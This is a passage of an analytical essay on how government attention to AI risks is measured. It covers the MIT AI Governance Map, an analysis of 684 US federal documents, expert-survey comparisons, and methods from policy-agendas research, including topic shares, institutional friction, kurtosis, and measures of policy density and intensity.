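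*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the April update, says that after the pilot the team replaced a five-point scoring scale with a more reliable three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. A score of 1 now means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A score of 3 means it sets out clear measures, typically in a paragraph or more. Coarser scales usually make it easier for coders to agree, but they lose information at the top of the scale, where a single solid paragraph and a 100-page act both score 3.

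The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes its results as indicative and says that a systematic validation study is still under way. Beside its chart of risks, the Initiative says that most of the documents are English-language texts from the American government, many of them proposals, so the patterns don't represent the world. It also says that the model sometimes wrongly counts a document as covering a risk because the text contains general language about governance.

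### Mentions and detail in 684 federal documents

The fullest use of the map so far came out in September 2026. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took the 684 documents that came from US federal authorities and had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These include executive orders, regulations and agency documents as well as bills and laws, and they include proposals as well as enacted measures. The team measured two things for each risk:

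breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ 684

depth = documents that treat it in detail (a score of 3) ÷ documents that mention it

| Risk | Mentions | Breadth | Detailed treatments | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
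| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |

The ranking of risks depends heavily on whether they are ordered by mentions or by depth. Among the 23 risks that appear at all, security weaknesses rank first by mentions but 17th by depth, while transparency rises from sixth to second. Twice as many documents mention security as mention transparency, yet the two have almost the same number of detailed treatments, 73 and 72. Security therefore looks like a much higher federal priority than transparency when counting mentions, but not when counting detailed treatments.

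Depth is also a flawed measure, because a risk can score well with very few documents. Toxic content ranks first with only 17 detailed treatments. The category includes child sexual abuse material, and bills on that subject probably deal with little else, so they easily devote a paragraph to it. For the risk that AI pursues its own goals, moving four documents from one score to the other would change the depth by more than ten percentage points. The number of detailed treatments is probably the best single figure for how many documents propose to do something about a risk. Of the 684 documents, 40 cover dangerous capabilities in detail and ten, or 1.5 per cent, cover AI pursuing its own goals in detail.

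Across all 24 risks there are 2,628 mentions, nearly four per document, and about 30 per cent of them are detailed. The true share would be higher if the model invented some of the others. For example, if 100 of the 332 security mentions were false in this way, the detailed share for security would be 31 per cent instead of 22. False mentions can therefore make a government look both more concerned about a risk and more superficial in dealing with it.

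Governance failure, meaning that rules and oversight can't keep up with AI, is the category most prone to this error. Under the scoring rules, a document counts only if it describes how oversight might fail. The model tends to apply the label to documents that merely use broad terms such as "risk management", and the April update still listed this as a weakness. An older version of the dashboard text for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* marked the category with an asterisk and said the model understood it too poorly to conclude that it was among the most covered. Hung and colleagues nonetheless keep it in their results, where it has the highest number of detailed treatments of any risk, and their abstract lists governance among the risks that get more attention. It would be safer to leave it out of any ranking until the validation study is finished.

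The count for weapons and cyberattacks is uncertain because the paper's appendix prints that category's definition under the name of the fraud category, and vice versa. The appendix lists 160 mentions under fraud and 112 under weapons. If the team swapped only the definitions when it made the table, these counts are right. If the names are wrong instead, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, and that risk moves from tenth place to seventh.

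### Do the documents match what experts worry about?

Hung and colleagues compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts, whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several anonymous rounds and sees the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

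Experts' ranking of AI risks differs from the ranking by mentions in federal documents. Saeri and colleagues found that experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Security weaknesses, the risk that federal documents mention most, were not in the experts' top five. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if policy continued as usual, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Only 21 federal documents mention power centralisation, and one treats it in detail.

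But experts don't produce a single ranking either. When Saeri's team asked the panel to name the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity. The panel members were specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Their answers are a useful benchmark, but a government could disagree with them without being wrong.

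Hung and colleagues chose a narrower comparison, by sector of the economy. The experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For each pair of a risk and a sector, the team converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the sector's share, which is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. In symbols, for risk *i* and sector *j*:

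ADᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − 1) ÷ 4 − nᵢⱼ ÷ nᵢ

AD is attention divergence, r is the experts' rating, nᵢ is the number of documents that mention the risk, and nᵢⱼ is the number that mention both the risk and the sector. Experts rated finance 5 for fraud, which converts to 1. Finance appears in 20 per cent of the documents in the fraud category, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

To get one score per sector, the team squared the 24 divergences, averaged them and took the square root:

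ADⱼ = √[(AD₁ⱼ² + AD₂ⱼ² + … + AD₂₄ⱼ²) ÷ 24]

Squaring gives extra weight to large divergences. It also removes the minus signs, so a sector gets a worse score whether documents mention it more or less than its rating implies.

A second score, the integrated governance divergence, brings in depth. It replaces the sector's share, s, with a blend of share and depth:

IGDᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − 1) ÷ 4 − √(sᵢⱼ × D′ᵢⱼ), where D′ᵢⱼ = 0.1 + 0.9Dᵢⱼ

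Among documents that mention both the risk and the sector, D is the proportion that treat the pair in detail. The 0.1 stops the blend from falling to zero when every mention is brief.

Finance and insurance has the largest divergence of any sector on the attention score. Experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on each of the map's seven broad groups of risks. When depth is included, finance and health care have the largest divergences. Public administration has one of the smallest on the attention score, because it appears in more than half of the documents in every group and experts thought it less vulnerable than most sectors. Halving the floor or leaving out AI welfare, which no document mentions, barely changes the rankings.

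Those checks test the formula's settings but not its design, which has a serious weakness. A sector that experts rate 5 reaches zero divergence only if every document on the risk mentions it, and even a sector rated 3 has to appear in half of them. Most documents are about one subject, so nearly every sector shows a gap, as the team acknowledges. The fraud category also covers humiliating or sexual images, so it can include a bill on sexual deepfakes, which has no reason to mention banks.

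One government might pass 14 laws on a risk, each dealing in detail with a different sector, while another passes one law that gives each of the 14 sectors a sentence.

| | Sector's share | Adjusted depth (D′) | Integrated divergence for a sector rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 detailed laws, one for each sector | 7% | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| One law with a sentence on each sector | 100% | 0.1 | 0.68 |

The formula gives better scores to broad documents, so a government that wrote a full law for every sector scores worse than one that wrote broad laws. Whether a legislature writes broad or narrow documents is mostly a matter of drafting habit. In the United States, where policymakers often regulate sector by sector, the formula will tend to produce divergences that reflect how the rules are organised.

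### Why a divergence is not a proven gap

Hung and colleagues call their scores a relative ranking of sectors and don't claim to have found a gap in regulation. They give several reasons. A vulnerability rating and a share of documents measure different things in different units, so subtracting one from the other can't give the size of a shortfall. Because the documents include proposals, the scores mainly reflect what officials and legislators have written about. A sector with many documents may still have weak rules, since a detailed measure can be impractical or ineffective.

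The most important reason is that AGORA leaves out most general laws. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated sectors in the United States, so they may need fewer AI-specific documents, yet they score as the most neglected. State rules are missing too.

The team argues that the divergence still deserves closer study, because general rules may not deal with problems such as opaque decisions or algorithmic manipulation. That is reasonable, and the map is a decent way to pick sectors for such a study. Someone would then have to read the banking and health rules and find a harm they don't cover. The team sometimes draws conclusions before that work is done. It writes, for example, that regulatory guidance seems to lag behind the demand implied by the experts' ratings. The ratings don't imply any particular demand, because Saeri's team never asked whether new rules would help,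 how much they would cost or which risks are easiest to reduce.

### Two explanations of the same pattern

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's dashboard has carried two explanations of why some risks get more coverage than others. Both versions of its text place security, robustness, privacy and transparency near the top, and AI welfare, multi-agent risks and power centralisation near the bottom. In the older version, the project inferred that lawmakers would put "attention and resources" into making models safe rather than into human-centred risks, giving AI welfare as an example. It added that the neglected risks might have thin coverage just because nobody had paid them much attention yet.

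The later text drops the claim about legislators. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now suggests that the pattern may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks for it already exist, or how closely it matches concepts regulators already use. None of these explanations depends on how much anyone cares about the topic. For example, a drafter can adapt a privacy clause from decades of privacy law but has almost nothing to copy for a clause on interactions among groups of AI systems.

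The number of documents that mention a risk does not show what resources a government commits to it, mainly because many documents in the archive are not in force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classified most of the documents as "hard law", meaning texts that create binding obligations, but only 43 per cent of these are enacted. Another 46 per cent are defunct, presumably including bills that died, and the rest are still proposals. The 57 per cent that are not enacted currently commit no money and bind nobody. If the same proportions held for the 332 federal documents that mention security weaknesses, about 140 would be in force.

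A proposed bill often shows only the attention of the member who introduced it, while getting one through Congress takes up far more of the agenda. Hung and colleagues cite a provision on research fellowships in flood forecasting, which lists AI as a possible research priority and took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. The map gives the same weight to a bill that nobody debated as to one that Congress spent two years on.

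The word "rather" is misleading too, because it implies a choice between risks. A document can mention all 24, so a drafter who adds a sentence on security does not have to leave out AI welfare. The older text also attributes documents from presidents and agencies to legislators.

Counting only enacted measures excludes proposals but doesn't clarify what "model safety" means. The Emerging Technology Observatory, using AGORA's own codes on its 147 entries from enacted federal laws, also found security to be the most common risk concept, followed by reliability and then safety. The similar order under a different set of codes is some evidence that the pattern isn't an artifact of the MIT model. But the Observatory attributes security's lead largely to defence legislation, and more than half of the entries labelled security concern cybersecurity. Entries labelled safety include provisions meant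 to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously where GPS doesn't work. Very little of this concerns severe harm from the most capable models.

A different choice of documents can reverse the ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 prominent instruments on 29 risks, including the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 international statement on AI safety) and the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. The alignment and control of AI systems scored highest of eight broad categories, but its closest counterpart in Hung's data, AI pursuing its own goals, appears in only 6 per cent of federal documents. Franklin picked instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, so the result depends heavily on that selection.

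Unlike the MIT scale, Franklin's scale also separates provisions from enforcement. A score of 2 means an instrument contains some provisions against a risk, and a 3 means it also has a way to enforce them. Only 2 per cent of the scores in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* were 3s, almost all of them for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. On the MIT scale, a voluntary guideline with a clear procedure and a statute with fines can both get the top score.

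### Looking for shared concerns instead of priorities

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for risks the two governments could usefully discuss, which doesn't require a ranking. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, 16 of them from companies, and read them line by line in the original languages. Using an adapted version of AGORA's codes, they extracted 430 quotations and judged how similarly the two countries understood each risk.

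| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

These labels don't depend on how many documents mention a risk, so imbalances in the sample distort them less than they would distort a ranking. The imbalances still matter, and much of the American evidence comes from President Biden's now-rescinded 2023 order on AI. The team also relied on discussion between coders and did not measure how closely the coders agreed. Two governments can agree closely about a risk that neither cares much about, and the researchers say that common ground isn't necessarily where talks would be most valuable.

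Reading the documents for meaning showed differences that a count of mentions would miss. American and Chinese documents both mention chemical weapons or hazardous chemicals, so a map would show both countries covering the subject. The Biden order addressed how much AI adds to what someone could already do with the internet. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standard on generative AI did mention the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed that mention.

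The weak rating for privacy may be the easiest to misread as a low priority, because Siddiqui and colleagues studied only AI-specific documents. They left out laws in neighbouring fields, including China's Personal Information Protection Law.

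## What has research on policy agendas learned about measuring attention?

Because an AI tracker contains only documents about AI, it can show whether a government writes more about bias than about weapons, but not whether it spends more time on AI than on housing or pensions. Political scientists have compared government attention across policy areas since the early 1990s, and their work is probably the best guide to what a count of government activity can measure.

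Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started with a handful of subjects, including nuclear power and pesticides, for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They read only the titles or abstracts of over 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings, and recorded the date and a few other facts about each. For pesticides and nuclear power, they also recorded whether each item promoted or criticised the industry, which is close to the split between promotion and safety that people now want to measure in AI policy.

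The two then proposed a database of every congressional hearing since 1947. According to *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019), the US National Science Foundation rejected the proposal as impossible. The foundation later paid for much of the work, and the Policy Agendas Project now offers records of over a million US federal government activities. A Danish version followed in the early 2000s, and by 2019 researchers had applied the method to the European Union, 18 countries and two American states.

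The wider network is the Comparative Agendas Project, a name Bevan (2015) calls a misnomer in *Gone Fishing* because the network consists of about two dozen projects with different funders and goals. They all study what Bevan calls policy attention, meaning the substance of the policy that a law, speech or news story deals with.

### One topic for every item

The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* has 21 major topics, such as health and defence, divided into 220 subtopics. Nearly every major topic has a "general" subtopic for broad items and an "other" subtopic for leftovers, so coders can place everything a government does. Coders give each item one subtopic, which also fixes its major topic. Each item therefore counts only once, whereas in AGORA one long act could count toward 43 subject totals.

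Giving each item a single topic leaves out whatever else it contains, so a hospital bill with a strong clause on diagnostic software counts only as health.

When categories go out of date, the Comparative Agendas Project changes its old records along with the new ones. According to its *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates*, the American team abolished one subtopic in 2019, moved unemployment insurance to another, and updated more than a dozen datasets to match, including those for congressional bills and the front page of the *New York Times*. If a tracker widens its rules only for new entries, its count will show a jump that doesn't reflect any change in what governments did.

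### Why shares and not totals

The agendas projects measure attention as a share:

share = items on a topic ÷ all items on the same agenda in the same period

Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman say they are interested in how governments allocate attention, because no government can tackle all its problems at once. A total doesn't show how governments divide their attention. The table gives yearly counts for an invented legislature.

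| Items on the agenda | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 20 |
| AI promotion | 10 | 30 |
| Everything else | 480 | 1,200 |
| Total | 500 | 1,250 |
| AI safety share | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| AI promotion share | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The number of AI safety items doubled in the second year, but the legislature handled two and a half times as much business, perhaps because it sat for longer or made bills easier to introduce. AI safety's share of the agenda therefore fell by a fifth.

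Shares can mislead too. Suppose a pandemic hits in year 3 and the legislature takes up 1,250 extra health items while everything else stays the same. The AI safety share halves, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Someone who only wants to compare safety with promotion can avoid this by using the ratio of safety items to promotion items, which stays at two to three.

Shares based on few items are also unstable. If a legislature passes 150 laws a year and the number on advanced-AI safety goes from two to three, that one additional law raises the share by half.

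### Where AI sits in the codebook

The Comparative Agendas Project's master codebook has 220 subtopics, and none of them names AI, although the project's *How to cite* page dates the codebook to 2025. The nearest is number 1709, Computers, which covers the computer industry, regulation of the internet and computer security. Grants for AI research would mostly go to 1798, for research and development in science and technology. Coders would put much other AI policy elsewhere, because they classify a policy by its subject and AI is often only the tool. The table applies the codebook's descriptions to some typical AI policies.

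| AI policy | Most likely subtopic |
|---|---|
| Safety tests for the most capable models | 1709 Computers |
| Grants for AI research | 1798 R&D |
| Limits on selling advanced chips abroad | 1803 Exports |
| Help for American companies that sell AI abroad | 1803 Exports |
| Clinical tests for a medical device that uses AI | 321 Drug Industry |
| Purchase of autonomous weapons | 1610 Procurement |
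| Sexual deepfakes of children | 1207 Child Abuse |

These seven policies fall under five major topics, so measuring only the share of attention that goes to technology would miss much of what a government does about AI. The two export policies, a chip restriction and a sales campaign, get the same code because subtopic 1803 covers "export regulation, subsidies, promotion, and control". Several other subtopics, including those for medical devices and commercial space flight, also combine regulation with promotion, so the agendas data do not separate safety from promotion.

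The project's datasets would still be useful for studying AI. The codebook advises anyone tracking a particular issue to read the summaries of items in related subtopics too. A researcher could search the summaries of all hearings for AI, mark those that qualify, and keep the existing topic codes. This would give the number of AI hearings alongside the number of all hearings, and the topic codes would show whether health committees or defence committees were paying attention.

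### Why hearings and laws tell different stories

A congressional committee can hold a hearing once its leaders decide to. A law needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A spending increase has to go through much of the same process and compete with every other programme for money. Political scientists call these obstacles institutional friction.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare friction in politics to friction in an earthquake. Tectonic plates stick while pressure builds, then slip suddenly. The size of the slip reflects the stored pressure, even if little changed that day. Governments likewise tend to respond too little to a growing problem and then too much.

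For example, suppose public concern about an issue grows by one unit a year. Committees respond straight away, but the legislature passes laws only when the backlog of concern reaches five units.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hearings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Laws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who counted only laws would conclude in year 4 that the legislature was ignoring the issue, and in year 5 that its priorities had suddenly changed. The hearings show that both conclusions are wrong.

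Because of the friction involved in passing laws, a year without AI laws is weak evidence that a government doesn't care about AI, and a burst of laws is weak evidence that it has just started to care. Friction also makes it risky to compare subjects across different kinds of document. Passing ten laws that promote AI takes far more effort than holding ten hearings on AI safety. A tracker that mixes guidelines, bills and statutes adds up items with very different amounts of friction.

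### Measuring the jumps

Until the 1990s, many scholars of budgeting believed in incrementalism, the theory that officials start from last year's figure and adjust it slightly. If officials always did this, yearly changes in spending would form a bell curve (a normal distribution), with many small changes and hardly any huge ones.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, tested this by pooling the yearly percentage changes in US federal budget authority, the legal permission to spend, across all categories of spending since the late 1940s. They examined the whole distribution rather than individual decisions, and found a much taller peak than a bell curve has, with fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones. Most programmes' budgets barely changed in most years, but occasionally one doubled or collapsed.

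In an article, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain this with a model of how people handle information. Policymakers can't follow every signal, so they ignore most until one becomes too strong to overlook, then overreact. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. Incrementalism, which they treat as a special case, accounts for the quiet years but not the jumps. The pattern of long stability broken by bursts is known as punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

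Researchers measure how punctuated a series is by its kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − m)²]²

Here *x* is a yearly change and *m* is the average change. Raising the difference between them to the fourth power gives rare, extreme changes a lot of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and higher values mean a taller peak and fatter tails.

Suppose a topic's share each year either stays the same or moves by a fixed amount, up as often as down. The kurtosis of the changes is then one divided by the proportion of years in which the share moves, whatever the size of the move. A topic that moves one year in three has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a bell curve, and a topic that moves one year in 20 has a kurtosis of 20. Kurtosis therefore measures how unevenly the changes are spread across years, not how much attention a topic gets.

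*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) had already compared different parts of the American system in this way. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, ranks such datasets by the friction involved and reports that friction accounts for most of the pattern in what governments produce.

The 2009 study added Belgium and Denmark to the comparison because parliamentary systems are supposed to turn a majority's wishes into policy more directly than the US system, where the framers of the constitution deliberately made it hard to act. The study used hundreds of thousands of records over several decades to cover three stages in each country: inputs such as elections and media coverage, policy processes such as bills and parliamentary questions, and outputs such as laws and budgets.

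Their design works around the fact that nobody can measure how serious all of a country's problems are. The team argues that changes in thousands of largely unrelated problems should add up to roughly a normal distribution, but the main test doesn't depend on that assumption. The Danish parliament's questions and the Danish budget respond to the same problems, so a difference between their distributions has to come from the institutions.

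Every distribution had higher kurtosis than a normal distribution. Within each country, kurtosis rose with the difficulty of making decisions, and it was generally higher for outputs than for inputs. Kurtosis also differed more between stages of the policy process than between countries.

Small numbers might explain part of the rise. A topic that goes from two laws one year to four the next has doubled, which seldom happens to a topic with 200 parliamentary questions. Budgets are a useful check because they are sums of money, not counts of a few items. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *Why are policy agendas punctuated* cites a study that found the same pattern in the budgets of seven countries, so small counts can't be the whole explanation.

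Friction probably isn't the whole explanation either. Walgrave and Vliegenthart note that even protests are punctuated, though they don't need a parliamentary majority. They point to cascades as another cause, in which people take up an issue because others have. State AI laws could easily spread this way, since most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on earlier ones in California and New York. A burst of similar laws may partly reflect copying, with later states giving the subject less thought than the first ones did.

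The 2009 team warns that its method may not work for a single policy area, where one war or drought can dominate the numbers. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the kurtosis of AI laws as a measure of friction. The general finding still applies to AI. Forms of attention that are easy to give change earlier and more smoothly than those that are hard to give.

### What topic counts miss

In *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*, Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015) reviewed what the agendas projects measure, how they measure it and how well they explain their findings. Their main criticism is that counting topics shows which issues a government dealt with but not what it decided. A law that sets up a licensing system for AI and a law that abolishes it would get the same code. The codes also don't measure importance, so a technical amendment counts as much as a landmark act.

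In reply, Jones (2015) defends the projects as measurement tools in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Projects as measurement systems*. On this view, they don't need to supply a full theory of policy, just as a thermometer doesn't need to explain the weather. The 2019 account of the project similarly describes its members as united by data rather than theory.

Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman also explain why they don't code direction. A bill to set a minimum wage looks left-wing, but it may replace a higher minimum with a lower one, or raise the minimum while making it easier to dismiss workers. A coder would need to know the history of each subject, and many subjects, such as water infrastructure, don't divide into left and right. The same difficulty led Baumgartner and Jones to drop their old code for promotion and criticism, which had worked for nuclear power and pesticides but which they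 could not define consistently across all hearings.

This is a good reason not to code direction for a million records, but a much weaker one for AI policy, which has at most a few hundred enacted measures a year in the trackers that cover the United States. The project's leaders encourage scholars to take the records on one subject and add direction themselves, and other researchers have already done so for abortion and stem-cell research in several countries.

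The research answers the question of importance less completely. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, write that political scientists used to think elites talked endlessly about issues they had no intention of acting on. They argue that later research refutes this, because rising attention to an issue makes serious policy change more likely. If so, attention is worth measuring even when it has produced no major law yet. But an average relationship doesn't show which of 150 state AI laws matter, or whether later changes will tighten or loosen the rules.

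The Yale political scientist David Mayhew identified important laws for *Divided We Govern* (1991), a study of whether Congress achieves less when different parties control it and the presidency. He first used newspaper articles from the end of each session to find the laws that journalists thought important at the time. He then searched books and articles by policy specialists, who could judge with hindsight. The two searches found 267 laws from 1946 to 1990, about a dozen of the hundreds that each two-year Congress usually passed. Divided control made little difference to how many important laws passed.

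Counting only the laws that specialists consider important can reverse a comparison. If a country passes 20 AI safety laws and 10 AI promotion laws, safety leads two to one in the full count. But if specialists consider two of the safety laws and five of the promotion laws important, promotion leads five to two.

Only the journalists' half of the method can be used for AI so far, since most of the laws are less than three years old. Journalists are likely to pick laws that caused a public fight, so their lists measure attention as well as importance. California's SB 53 would surely make such a list, but a dull clause that gave a regulator the power to withdraw a model might not, even if it mattered more.

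### Can emphasis reveal a position?

The agendas projects treat attention and position as separate, but researchers in the Manifesto Project, which has analysed party programmes from dozens of countries, have argued that a party's attention to an issue reveals its position. Their coders split each programme into single statements and assign each to one of 56 main categories. The share of statements in a category measures how much the party emphasises it.

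The argument is that parties compete mainly by stressing different issues, because on many issues only one position is respectable. For example, no party campaigns for worse schools, and a party that wants to spend less on them talks about tax instead. So if a large share of a party's statements are about schools, that indicates it supports spending on them. The project's left-right score adds up the shares of statements in a set of right-wing categories and subtracts the shares in a set of left-wing ones.

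If this works for AI, the share of a government's documents that deal with safety would indicate its stance on safety as well as its attention to it. This is somewhat plausible, because few governments would publish a strategy in favour of dangerous AI, and a government that doesn't want safety rules can write about growth and data centres instead. The share of a national AI strategy that deals with safety is therefore probably a fair sign of what the government wants readers to think it values.

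The argument is much weaker for laws and regulations, because a government can't repeal or postpone a rule without mentioning it. President Trump's January 2025 order addressed the Biden administration's safety framework to replace it. In the dispute over state AI laws, both sides wrote about the same laws. Even the Manifesto Project doesn't rely on emphasis alone, since it has separate categories for favourable and unfavourable statements on subjects such as the military and the European Union.

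### Attention to AI in Congress and in 75 legislatures

Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The series doesn't include the total number of witnesses Congress heard on all subjects, so it can't be used on its own to calculate AI's share.

The missing total hardly matters for the long-run trend. To cancel out a twentyfold rise, Congress would have to have heard twenty times as many witnesses overall in 2025 as in 2017, which is implausible. But the 22 per cent drop between 2023 and 2025 could reflect a fall in the total. If Congress heard 8,000 witnesses in 2023 and 6,000 in 2025, for example, AI's share would have risen slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7 per cent. Such a fall is plausible, since the House held no votes for nearly eight weeks around the government shutdown of autumn 2025. The drop therefore doesn't show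 that Congress lost interest in AI.

Stanford HAI's count of AI mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries has the same gap. Mentions rose 21.3 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and have grown more than ninefold since 2016. The ninefold rise is too large for longer sessions to explain. The 2024 rise is harder to interpret because many countries, including India and the United Kingdom, held national elections that year, and parliaments seldom sit during a campaign. If total business shrank, AI's share of it rose by more than 21.3 per cent. A mention can also reflect very little attention, since a speech that lists AI among ten threats or opportunities can produce one.

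These figures, compared with later steps in the process, fit the idea of friction. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, Congress heard seven times as many AI witnesses as in 2022. A year later, federal AI regulations more than doubled, and state AI laws rose from 49 to 131. This is only one episode, though, and the states don't take their agenda from Congress, so the order could be a coincidence.

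The change in who testifies hints at stance. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37 per cent in 2025 (about 38 of 102 witnesses), while government's share fell from 35 to 10 per cent. Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman note that researchers can often infer a position from the speaker. By that reasoning, most of the industry witnesses in 2025 would probably oppose heavy restrictions. But some AI companies ask for safety rules, and committees also call company executives to criticise them.

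The breakdown by subject comes closest to answering the question about safety, because each subject can be measured as a share of all AI witnesses. The table shows selected subjects for the House from 2017 to 2025, when it heard 283 AI witnesses.

| Subject of the hearing | House witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General AI governance | 60 | 21% |
| National security and defence | 49 | 17% |
| Finance and economic policy | 36 | 13% |
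| R&D and innovation | 30 | 11% |
| User risks, rights and protections | 20 | 7% |
| Privacy and legal | 18 | 6% |

If only the hearings on user risks count as safety, safety's share is 7 per cent. Adding privacy and general governance raises it to 35 per cent. The true share could be inside or outside that range, since a hearing on national security may be about buying AI weapons or about stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons. None of the subjects corresponds to advanced-AI safety. A hearing on the most capable models would probably fall under general governance, together with hearings on competing with China.

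Stanford's list covers only a few hundred witnesses, so a small team could read the transcripts and code each witness's main concern and whether the witness asked for more or fewer rules. Dividing each year's AI totals by the number of witnesses Congress heard on all subjects would then give AI's share of witnesses, which the totals alone don't show.

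## How can symbolic policy be told from policy with force?

A government can give an issue a lot of attention and still do little about it. Symbolic policy expresses concern or intent without the means to act on it. The idea comes mostly from the American political scientist Murray Edelman, who asked in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) why the public tends to lose interest in a problem once a law against it has passed, even if the law changes little.

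In Edelman's account, the companies in an industry are few and organised, and they want specific things, such as a licence or a lenient inspector, so they keep watching after a law passes. The wider public is scattered and can't follow the details, and a law with a stern title reassures people that someone has dealt with the problem. Edelman thought that the laws with the most dramatic language often did the least to change who gets what. If so, trackers are likely to over-collect symbolic laws, because those laws state their purpose clearly.

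Policy documents without legal force can still influence later law. The OECD's AI principles were not binding when governments adopted them in 2019, but the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in much the same words as the OECD does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Sixteen months later, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one. California might have passed that law anyway, but the requirement was easier to accept because the biggest companies had already promised something similar.

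This defence of declarations is reasonable and testable, since later laws should borrow from the declarations that mattered. But the test takes years. At signing, a declaration that will lead to a law looks the same as one that won't, and a tracker counts both.

### The number of rules and their strictness

Researchers who study environmental policy separate how many rules a country has from how much the rules demand. Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, call the first density and the second intensity. Density measures how many things a government regulates, such as sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations, and how many instruments it uses, such as limits and taxes. Intensity measures how strict each instrument is and how many people or companies it reaches. Halving an emission limit and extending it to smaller power stations would both raise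 intensity but leave density unchanged.

The team applied this to clean air rules in 24 rich democracies from 1976 to 2003, with 20 regulated items and 12 types of instrument. They counted changes in both directions:

density = items and instruments added − items and instruments abolished

intensity = rules tightened or widened − rules loosened or narrowed

Subtracting abolished and loosened rules clearly improves on a running total. But the intensity measure is still a count, so cutting a limit by 1 per cent adds as much as cutting it by 90 per cent. The team accepted this because they saw no good way to put a tax and an emission limit on the same scale.

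Density and intensity can move in opposite directions. A government that has to adopt new rules under international law may compensate its companies by relaxing old ones. In the clean air data, the two rose together so closely that the team had to test them in separate models, so a count of clean air rules would have been a fair guide to strictness. Knill and colleagues expect this in young policy fields, where almost any new law is stricter than having none. This supports counting AI laws, but clean air rules were seldom weakened in those years, whereas governments have already reversed or delayed several major AI rules.

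### A six-part score for each policy

The most developed attempt to weigh policies individually comes from climate research. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) scores each policy on six parts, each from 0 to 1. Schaffrin's doctoral thesis, *Policy Change* (2013), contains an earlier version of the article and sets out the scoring rules.

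| Part | How an energy policy earns points |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Its target as a share of a benchmark for 2050: an 80 per cent cut in emissions, or fully renewable energy |
| Scope | About half a point for the groups it covers (households and companies, supply and demand) and half for the energy sources |
| Integration | Half a point for links to other policies, one point if it belongs to a package with an overall framework |
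| Budget | Its yearly cost as a share of public spending on energy, or the burden it imposes as a share of value-added tax revenue |
| Implementation | A quarter point each for named actors and rules, a single responsible body, fixed procedures, and penalties |
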